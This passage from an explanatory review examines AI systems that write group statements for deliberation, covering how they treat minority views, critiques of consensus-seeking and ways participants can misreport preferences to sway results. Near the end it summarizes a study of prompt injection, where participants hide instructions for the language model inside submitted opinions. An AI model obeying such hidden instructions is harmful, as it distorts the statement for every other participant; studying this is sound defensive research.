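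Tessler and colleagues tested whether people had moved towards the majority simply because they saw more statements on its side. They found no relationship between the share of such statements and the movement (*p* = 0.37), and concluded that the content of the statements was responsible. The ratings can't show whether minority members found the majority's reasons persuasive or gave way once they could tell that they were outnumbered.

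### Summaries of a thousand opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives a less favourable picture of how language models treat minorities in much larger groups. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one asking for a position on tariff policy and the other an open-ended question about how AI changes people's lives.

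The researchers also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Language models then summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question. DeliberationJudge, the small model described earlier, predicted how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every language model's summaries scored lower for the self-described minority than for everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main test differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented opinions overall. The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of minority opinions on that question, which made those opinions easier to overlook.

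People don't always know whether their views are unusual, so the team also used the text itself to find minority views. It turned each opinion into an embedding and picked out the tenth least like their neighbours. It did this separately for each position on tariffs and each of eight AI topics. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For the same number of opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

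The two methods mostly found different people, overlapping by less than 10%. One person who said they were in the minority wanted more data before judging the tariffs, which was close to what many others had written. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel part of a minority. The researchers suggest that the models overlook people like the first because they write less confidently, and people like the second because few others make the same argument.

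All these scores are a model's predictions, and nobody asked the minority members what they thought of the summaries. DeliberationJudge predicts people's ratings only moderately well, and it might give hesitant or unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. The comparison with randomly picked opinions wouldn't reveal this, because most of those opinions are neither hesitant nor unusual.

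Some gap is also unavoidable. A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out that one participant used AI to help brew kombucha. Leaving out a position that 100 people share would be much worse, but an average gap doesn't show how often this happens.

### Reconciling the two results

The two studies use different standards. The Habermas Machine's initial statements gave minorities proportional weight, but the statements were still further from minority opinions than from majority ones. Scoring them with DeliberationJudge might well have shown a gap too.

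Group size probably matters as well. In a group of five, a lone dissenter writes about a fifth of the text that the drafting model reads, compared with about a thousandth in a group of 1,000.

The tasks also differed. The Habermas Machine predicts how each member would rank every draft and then lets members criticize the winning one, while the summarizing models did neither. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that criticism helps minorities, though minority members must notice what is missing and write about it.

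Nobody has yet shown that the machine's results for minorities hold in large groups. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in such groups might produce short, bland statements. Their suggestion of dividing 1,000 residents into tables of ten could disadvantage small minorities. If organizers seated people at random, a view held by 10% of residents would be missing from about 35% of the tables, and its supporters would make up at least half of only about one table in 600. If each table's statement mainly followed its majority, the view could disappear before anyone combined the statements.

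The drafts could also be a problem at any scale, because the system can choose only from what the model writes. The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other special mechanism for making the drafts diverse. Tessler and colleagues now say that the drafts should reflect the balance of opinion on average, with some leaning towards different sides.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

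Some critics think a better balance between majority and minority would still miss the point of deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine embodies a very narrow idea of it. In deliberative democracy, collective decisions are supposed to rest on public reasoning among free and equal citizens. The machine's participants instead write their opinions and judge its statements in private, so they don't have to defend their views to each other or answer challenges.

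Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, when deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. If a participant does change their mind, the cause is an algorithm's prediction of what the group will accept, not a good reason given by another participant.

The third objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that the designers misunderstood Habermas, who described consensus as "unattainable". Habermas wanted people to argue with a willingness to agree, but he accepted that a discussion could end without agreement and held that any outcome had to remain open to challenge. The machine always returns a statement, so a group has no direct way to conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable.

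Palomo Hernández judged the published design, not the system in use, and some of the criticism goes too far. The claim that the machine treats opinions as fixed is hard to reconcile with its effect on participants, whose positions converged after they read and criticized group statements. A group statement can also describe a disagreement if the drafting model includes it. But the objection about giving reasons is strong, because participants encounter one another's arguments only as the drafting model restates them.

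Revel and Pénigaud question whether there is a definite collective will for such a system to find. In one of their examples, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them *a* > *b* > *c*, two rank them *b* > *c* > *a*, and one ranks them *c* > *b* > *a*. Option *b* beats *a* in a Borda count by 9 points to 8, but the Schulze method would choose *a*, because four of the seven voters prefer it to each alternative. The same preferences can therefore produce different "common ground" depending on the voting rule.

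Revel and Pénigaud are also concerned that these systems infer people's preferences instead of letting people express them. Voters in an ordinary election can see that every ballot counts once, but participants can't check that a neural network has treated everyone's paragraph equally, so Revel and Pénigaud doubt that participants can give informed consent to the result. The Habermas Machine partly avoids this problem by having participants rank the last four statements themselves, but they never see the drafts that the simulated election rejected.

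A search for agreement can also hide how divided people are. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with the members of each party agreeing among themselves on all but a few issues. One Republican and one Democrat share a view that nobody else holds. If a system scores each statement by its approval in the party that likes it less, this view gets 1%, while a statement backed by every Republican and no Democrat gets 0%. The system would present a view held by two of the 200 people as the best bridge between the parties. A minimum score, like the one Community Notes uses, would prevent this.

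Revel and Pénigaud conclude that people can use these tools to understand themselves as a group and find possible directions, but shouldn't use them to make binding decisions. They add that a "mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation".

The designers agree with part of this. Tessler and colleagues recommend the machine only as part of a larger process, and they wrote in 2024 that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a form of "settled disagreement". In their 2026 paper, they suggested that a statement could say "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for a later discussion or vote. They also defended private input, since people may be more willing to share their real views when other participants can't judge them for it.

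The "settled disagreement" reply makes the endorsement ratings harder to interpret. If people can endorse a statement because it fairly describes their differences, high endorsement doesn't show that they agree on the issue. The experiments asked whether participants personally agreed with the statement, which could mean that they shared its view or that they found its description fair. When asked which better expressed their current view, participants usually chose the final group statement over their original opinion, so many of them must have seen it as more than a fair description. Future experiments could ask separately whether a statement expresses the participant's own view and whether it describes the group accurately.

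### Who stays away

No rule for combining opinions can protect people who don't take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, used the survey of 1,850 people in Germany mentioned earlier to test whether AI puts people off taking part. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting members or summarizing what they said. The researchers randomly attributed three of these tasks to AI and three to people.

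When AI performed the task, respondents were 0.30 points less willing to take part (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34) and expected the deliberation to be 0.29 points worse (0.26 to 0.32). These effects are fairly small, about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation.

Respondents were especially hesitant about the kind of work that group-statement systems do, such as summarizing contributions and aggregating opinions. They didn't mind AI checking facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think current AI is less suited to that. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance.

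The people who stay away would therefore tend to have something in common. This could matter most in consultations about AI itself, like the one on chatbot personalization, because the results could understate public scepticism. However, stated interest in a hypothetical event doesn't show how many people would actually refuse. The Habermas Machine's participants often said they liked the process, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

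### Ways to keep dissent visible

One alternative is to use AI only to prepare people for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, reports a randomized experiment in which 1,173 people in the United States deliberated in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants used a chatbot that helped them reflect on the issue without directing them towards a view. Others reflected without help or had no reflection phase.

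The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which covers criteria such as how well people justify their positions and whether they treat others with respect. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no reflection phase and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected unaided. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the groups with no reflection phase.

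The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. After reflecting with the chatbot, participants also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a better understanding of their reasoning.

This approach avoids Palomo Hernández's main objection, because people still give their reasons to one another and no model writes a statement for them. The improvement is modest, though, and a better discussion doesn't guarantee that the minority has more influence over the result. A group that needs a written position would still have to produce one.

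Revel and Pénigaud propose tools they call AI Reflectors. To help people reflect, a language model would ask about their views and offer them facts, counterarguments and other people's experiences. It would then summarize where people agree and where their differences can't be reconciled, possibly without predicting who would endorse the summary.

That would make disagreement part of the intended output, but the synthesis would be much like the summaries that scored worse for minorities in the 2025 study. Finding out why a view was missing would also be harder, because there might be no predicted votes to inspect. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that their design is less interpretable. They suggest giving models deliberately unbalanced sets of opinions to see whether the summaries exaggerate the majority's view.

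A smaller change would be to publish dissents next to the group statement, as many courts do with their judgments. Tessler and colleagues briefly mention a related idea, in which participants challenge one another's factual claims and AI helps write dissenting notes. A voting method like the Habermas Machine's would then pick the notes with broad support to show the whole group.

That condition may work for factual corrections, but it would let the majority hide a note explaining why a minority objects. A threshold based on group size, like the one for slates, would suit such notes better. For example, any fifth of the participants could have the right to publish one. In a group of five, anyone who disagreed with the final statement could add a note. In a group of 1,000, a note would need 200 supporters, so there could be at most five notes if each person supported only one.

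Publishing dissents wouldn't help if the reward model had predicted a participant's objections wrongly and steered the group towards the wrong drafts. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask people for more information when its predictions about them are uncertain. Both measures would probably help people with unusual views the most, since a model trained on other people's preferences is more likely to be wrong about them.

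## How participants could misreport to sway the result

Group-statement systems rely on people writing what they think, but participants may get a result they prefer by misstating their views. If participants could see and correct the reward model's predictions about them, they could fix its mistakes, but they could also change accurate predictions.

### Where participants can influence the result

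People can affect the Habermas Machine's statements in four ways:

- **The opinion.** The drafting model and the reward model both read it, so it affects which statements exist and how they score.
- **The critique.** Participants write it after seeing the first winner, so they have a better idea of what to push against.
- **The ranking.** Participants rank the last four statements themselves, as on an ordinary ballot.
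- **Ratings and rankings given during training.** These shape the predictions for every later group.

A single person has little influence over training, because the 2022 reward model learned from about a thousand people. Bakker and colleagues' consistency check catches careless raters, but someone who lies consistently would pass it. The paid raters had no obvious reason to lie about policies that nobody was going to enact. People in an organised campaign might have a reason if a government planned to use the system.

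Participants may also be tempted to exaggerate their objections in the critique round. Revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the initial ones did, so a participant who is fairly happy with the winning initial statement may still gain by complaining about it. If everyone did this, the critiques would no longer show which objections were serious.

Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from their ratings, so raters can misrepresent their viewpoint too. In the earlier example, all 80 raters on one side and two of the 20 on the other found a note helpful, which gave it an intercept of 0.55. Suppose four people on the larger side had rated other notes in a way that made the system count them on the smaller side. Approval on the smaller side would then be six out of 24, or 25%, and the intercept would rise to 0.625, although nobody had changed their rating of this note.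 The four would have had to support notes they disagreed with, which is a deterrent.

### Words instead of a ballot

Participants who type an opinion can't directly rank a statement last, as a voter can, because the reward model turns their text into scores. To lower one statement's score without lowering another's, they have to guess how their wording will affect each score, before the statements exist and without seeing anyone else's opinion.

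Both the reward model and the drafting model receive participants' written opinions. A participant who pretends to reject a compromise might therefore lower its score or keep the drafting model from writing it at all. The 2022 exclusion test showed that individual opinions affect the result, but it did not show how precisely a participant could steer it.

Honesty is harder to define for a written opinion than for a ranked ballot. An honest ballot lists the options in the voter's real order of preference. But someone who wants lower speed limits and would settle for better enforcement could write only about the lower limits. Everything they wrote would be true, but not mentioning that they would accept better enforcement could lower their predicted endorsement of that compromise, just as a lie could. Most theory about misreporting compares a false report with a single truthful one, so it fits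 rankings and ratings better than written opinions.

### Changing the winner among three statements

In the earlier example, the five people's scores were 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1 for A; 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3 for B; and 4 from everyone for C. Suppose these scores are accurate and one person can change their own through the text they write. Under each of the three welfare objectives, someone has a reason to do so.

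| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner | Value to the person misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | C | The first person seems to rate C 2 instead of 4 | B | 6 instead of 4 |
| Mean | A | The fifth person seems to rate B 7 instead of 3 | B | 3 instead of 1 |
| Product | B | The first person seems to rate B 4 instead of 6 | A | 7 instead of 6 |

Under the minimum, C's lowest score falls to 2 while B's stays at 3. Under the mean, B's total rises to 29, just above A's 28. Under the product, B drops from 2,700 to 1,800, below A's 2,058.

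The minimum is especially easy to exploit, because one person can make a statement lose by pretending to hate it. If scores had no limits, the first person could make A win by scoring both B and C below 1, and the fifth person could make C win under the mean by scoring it above 12. A seven-point scale prevents both, so training a reward model to predict ratings on a fixed scale would also limit exaggeration.

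Misreporting can backfire. The fifth person likes C best, but the product rule picks B. Suppose that person tries to get C chosen by appearing to rate it 7 instead of 4, and B 1 instead of 3. C's product rises to 1,792 and B's falls to 900, but A's is still 2,058, so A wins. The fifth person ends up with a statement they actually rate 1 instead of one they rate 3. They would have needed to know the other four people's scores to foresee this.

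Under pairwise majority, A beats both B and C by 4 votes to 1, and the fifth person cannot change that, whatever they write about their own preferences. The other four already have their favourite, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

With other preferences, participants can gain by misreporting. In the earlier example of a Schulze election with seven participants, three ranked the statements X, Y, Z; two ranked them Y, Z, X; and two ranked them Z, X, Y. X won, although the two participants who ranked Y first liked it least. If both of them put Z first instead, Z is at the top of four of the seven ballots and wins, so they get their second choice rather than their last. If only one of them does this, X and Z tie.

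### Why changing the rule doesn't solve the problem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that almost no rule based on rankings is strategyproof. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of their theorem, which is that if a rule involves no chance, lets each of at least three options win, and doesn't always follow one particular voter, then for some set of preferences a voter gains by lying.

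With 16 drafts, participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Schulze method, the Borda count and any veto procedure that involves no chance. For instance, when people take turns striking out drafts, someone who expects others to strike out a bad draft can save their own strike for a different one.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where voting for the one you prefer can never hurt you. The Habermas Machine ends with such a choice, between the initial winning statement and the revised one. If participants made that choice by majority vote, nobody would have a reason to lie at that step, although earlier misreporting could still affect which two statements reach it.

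The theorem also does not show how often participants would gain by lying. It could be possible to manipulate a rule only in rare situations that no participant would recognise.

### The cost of a strategyproof method

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the people whose comparisons train a language model try to influence it. Each of *k* labelers has their own reward function, and the developer wants to maximize the average reward.

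They show that training on the mean and training on the minimum can both be gamed. In their example for the mean, the first labeler cares only about one feature of an answer, and the second cares only about another. Answer *a* has half a unit of each feature, while *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, *a* totals 1 and *b* totals 0.75, so *a* wins. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, *a* falls to 0.5 and *b* wins. In a group discussion, this would be like objecting to a measure you don't mind because somebody else wants it.

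The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. In another example, a single labeler pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, and the trained model loses almost all the value it could have had for the others.

But making the method strategyproof is also expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method satisfies

$$\frac{\text{total reward it achieves}}{\text{highest possible total reward}} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

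With five labelers, the upper bound is a fifth of what was possible. More comparisons don't raise it, because it holds even when the developer knows everyone's reported preferences perfectly.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule that picks whichever option the method would pick. Each labeler gets a reward of 1 for their favourite option, very slightly less for their second choice and almost nothing for the rest. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then either always follow the same labeler or have at most two possible outcomes.

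Suppose the method picks the first labeler's favourite option. If everyone else ranks that option last, and their favourite is the first labeler's second choice, the method picks an option with a total reward of 1 when another was worth almost *k*. If the method can only choose between two options, everyone might prefer two others, and the total reward of its choice would be close to zero.

Choosing by lottery doesn't improve the bound. A strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that follow one labeler and rules limited to two options. Suppose every labeler has a different favourite but the same second choice. Following a randomly drawn labeler gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost *k*. The rules limited to two options rarely help, because the designers must fix each pair in advance and there can be many possible second choices.

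This second case matters most for group statements, because these systems are meant to find a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite. A strategyproof rule can miss that compromise.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy that estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and trains on cautious estimates of those medians. If three people value a feature at 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3, and the third person can't raise it by claiming 100. Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler.

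The remedy would be hard to use for a small group. Its welfare loss includes a term that shrinks only as the number of labelers grows, and five is very few. The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, but it can't if it has to pick one of 16 finished statements.

### More options when preferences are linear

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find a larger set of strategyproof rules by restricting the preferences people can have. They consider a model that makes many choices, each between two answers. They assume that each person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and that a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities across choices.

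Voting by issues is one strategyproof rule in this setting. People vote on each choice separately, and only the side they prefer counts. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because strength of feeling doesn't count, and voting against your preferred side can only hurt you.

Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences, is also strategyproof. In the example with five people, it would choose A with probability 4/5 and C with probability 1/5. B would never win, because it is nobody's favourite.

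The 2026 paper therefore widens the choice of rules but doesn't remove the loss of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose an unlimited share of the possible welfare when most people weakly prefer something that a few strongly oppose. On four sets of real judgments, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited because preferences weren't that extreme. But some people in the chatbot data did worse than if the model had chosen its answers at random.

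They also show that ordinary pooled preference training approaches voting by issues if labelers are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those the model will face. This result applies to a model whose answers vary in line with how the labelers split, so although it sounds more reassuring than the 2025 result, it doesn't cover a system that always returns the highest-scoring statement.

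Voting by issues would require a designer to split the group statement into separate proposals, such as lower speed limits and more enforcement, and hold a vote on each. People could still have a reason to vote strategically if their view of one proposal depends on whether another passes. For example, someone might support more enforcement only if the speed limits stay the same. The approved proposals might also not fit together.

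### Paying people to be honest

Another approach is to charge people for their influence. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for whatever the others lose because that participant took part.

Suppose each point in the example with A, B and C is worth £1. With honest reports, A wins and is worth £27 to the first four people. If the fifth person misreports to make B win, B is worth only £22 to the other four, so the fifth person has to pay the £5 difference. The fifth person values B only £2 more than A, so would lose £3 by lying.

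Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, explain why VCG payments don't carry over easily to language models. The payments require finding the option with the highest total value, and nobody can search every possible text for it. If the system uses a good text instead of the best one, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

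The alternative, MOSAIC, samples a limited number of replies and picks one at random, favoring replies that advertisers value and that an ordinary language model would be likely to write. It uses a different payment formula that matches this random choice, so honest reporting is still the best strategy even when the sample is small.

*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko et al., 2024) adapts VCG payments to cases where participants also have useful information, such as what users are likely to click on. Participants pay for the bias they introduce into the model's output, and they pay more when that bias has a larger effect.

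Both papers use advertising as an application. Payments suit it well because advertisers can put a price on being mentioned and expect to pay, and the platform wants the revenue. In a public consultation, the same scheme would sell influence over the group statement. A wealthy participant could afford to pay more for the same change, and the system would treat the higher payment as a sign of caring more. Soumalias and colleagues limit their method to settings where charging people is reasonable, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments are often impractical.

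Organisers could pay participants for honest answers instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which uses other people's reports to set each person's reward when there is no correct answer to check against. In one version, Bayesian truth serum, people also predict how others will answer, and they earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted.

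Such a reward could encourage paid raters to take care. It is less likely to stop someone who wants a particular policy from misreporting, because the reward would have to be worth more to them than the result. A simpler scheme that pays people for matching someone else's answer could push those with unusual views to hide them.

### Whether the Schulze method resists strategic voting

Supporters of a voting rule sometimes say that it resists strategic voting. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* notes that this can mean either that opportunities to gain by lying are rare or that they are hard to find.

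The Schulze method's independence of clones doesn't establish either, because it does nothing to stop participants from ranking the existing statements dishonestly.

The closest evidence comes from simulated elections. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* compares eight voting rules and finds instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategic voting in general. The Borda count, approval voting, range voting and Coombs (a runoff that eliminates the option with the most last-place votes) are the most vulnerable.

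Range voting is the same as choosing by the mean score, so DeepMind's move from averages to a ranked rule may well have reduced the problem. The eight rules include MinMax, which usually picks the same winner as Schulze and falls in neither the best nor the worst group. That placement may not apply to Schulze, because two rules can pick the same winner when everyone is honest and still differ in how easily people can exploit them. Schulze plausibly resists strategy better than averaging does, but whether it does so better than instant runoff is unproven.

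One participant's lie is more likely to work in a small group than in a large election. In a group of five, for example, one person can reverse any 3-to-2 majority. But participants submit their rankings without seeing anyone else's, so they may not know which lie would help.

### Tests with language models and people

A participant could ask a language model for help finding a useful lie. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure how well models do this. It gives a model one voter's true preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule, and a program checks every possible ballot to see which ones would benefit that voter.

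They haven't published any results for language models, so nobody can yet say from this benchmark how often models succeed. They report only how often a randomly chosen valid ballot would improve the result in elections where an improvement was possible:

| Rule | Random ballots that pay |
|---|---|
| Borda | 13% |
| Approval | 19% |
| Copeland | 22% |
| Plurality | 27% |
| Instant runoff | 30% |

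These figures don't show which rules are safest. The researchers deliberately made half the elections under each rule manipulable, so the table can't show how often such elections arise. Instant runoff has the highest figure in the table, but in an earlier study that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarize, it was comparatively hard for neural networks with limited information to manipulate, while the Borda count was comparatively easy. The benchmark doesn't include Schulze. The most similar rule in the table is Copeland, which counts each option's pairwise wins.

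Some evidence comes from matching, where a system assigns people to places or partners. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language models often got a better match by misreporting their preferences under the Boston mechanism. That mechanism gives priority to those who rank an option first, so it is fairly easy to see which lie would help. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left the models worse off. The models knew all the preferences and quotas, unlike participants in a group-statement session.

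A strategyproof rule wouldn't guarantee honesty either. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests how the presentation of auctions and matching rules affects language models, notes that people often misreport even when honesty is their best strategy. Organisers would have to explain the rule clearly enough for participants to believe that lying can't help them.

Participants could also hide instructions for the language model in the opinions they submit. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. They found that three small models were most vulnerable when a group's opinions were evenly balanced. Their defenses helped a lot when the group clearly leaned one way, but much less when it was balanced.

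No published experiment appears to have asked people to try to manipulate a consensus system. In some groups, researchers could offer one randomly chosen member a bonus if the final statement moved towards a position that member was known to hold, then compare the results with groups where nobody was offered a bonus. They could tell only some of these members how the system chooses statements, to test whether knowing the rule makes manipulation easier. They could also check whether the critique and the final ranking undo the effect of a misleading opinion or give the person another chance to mislead.
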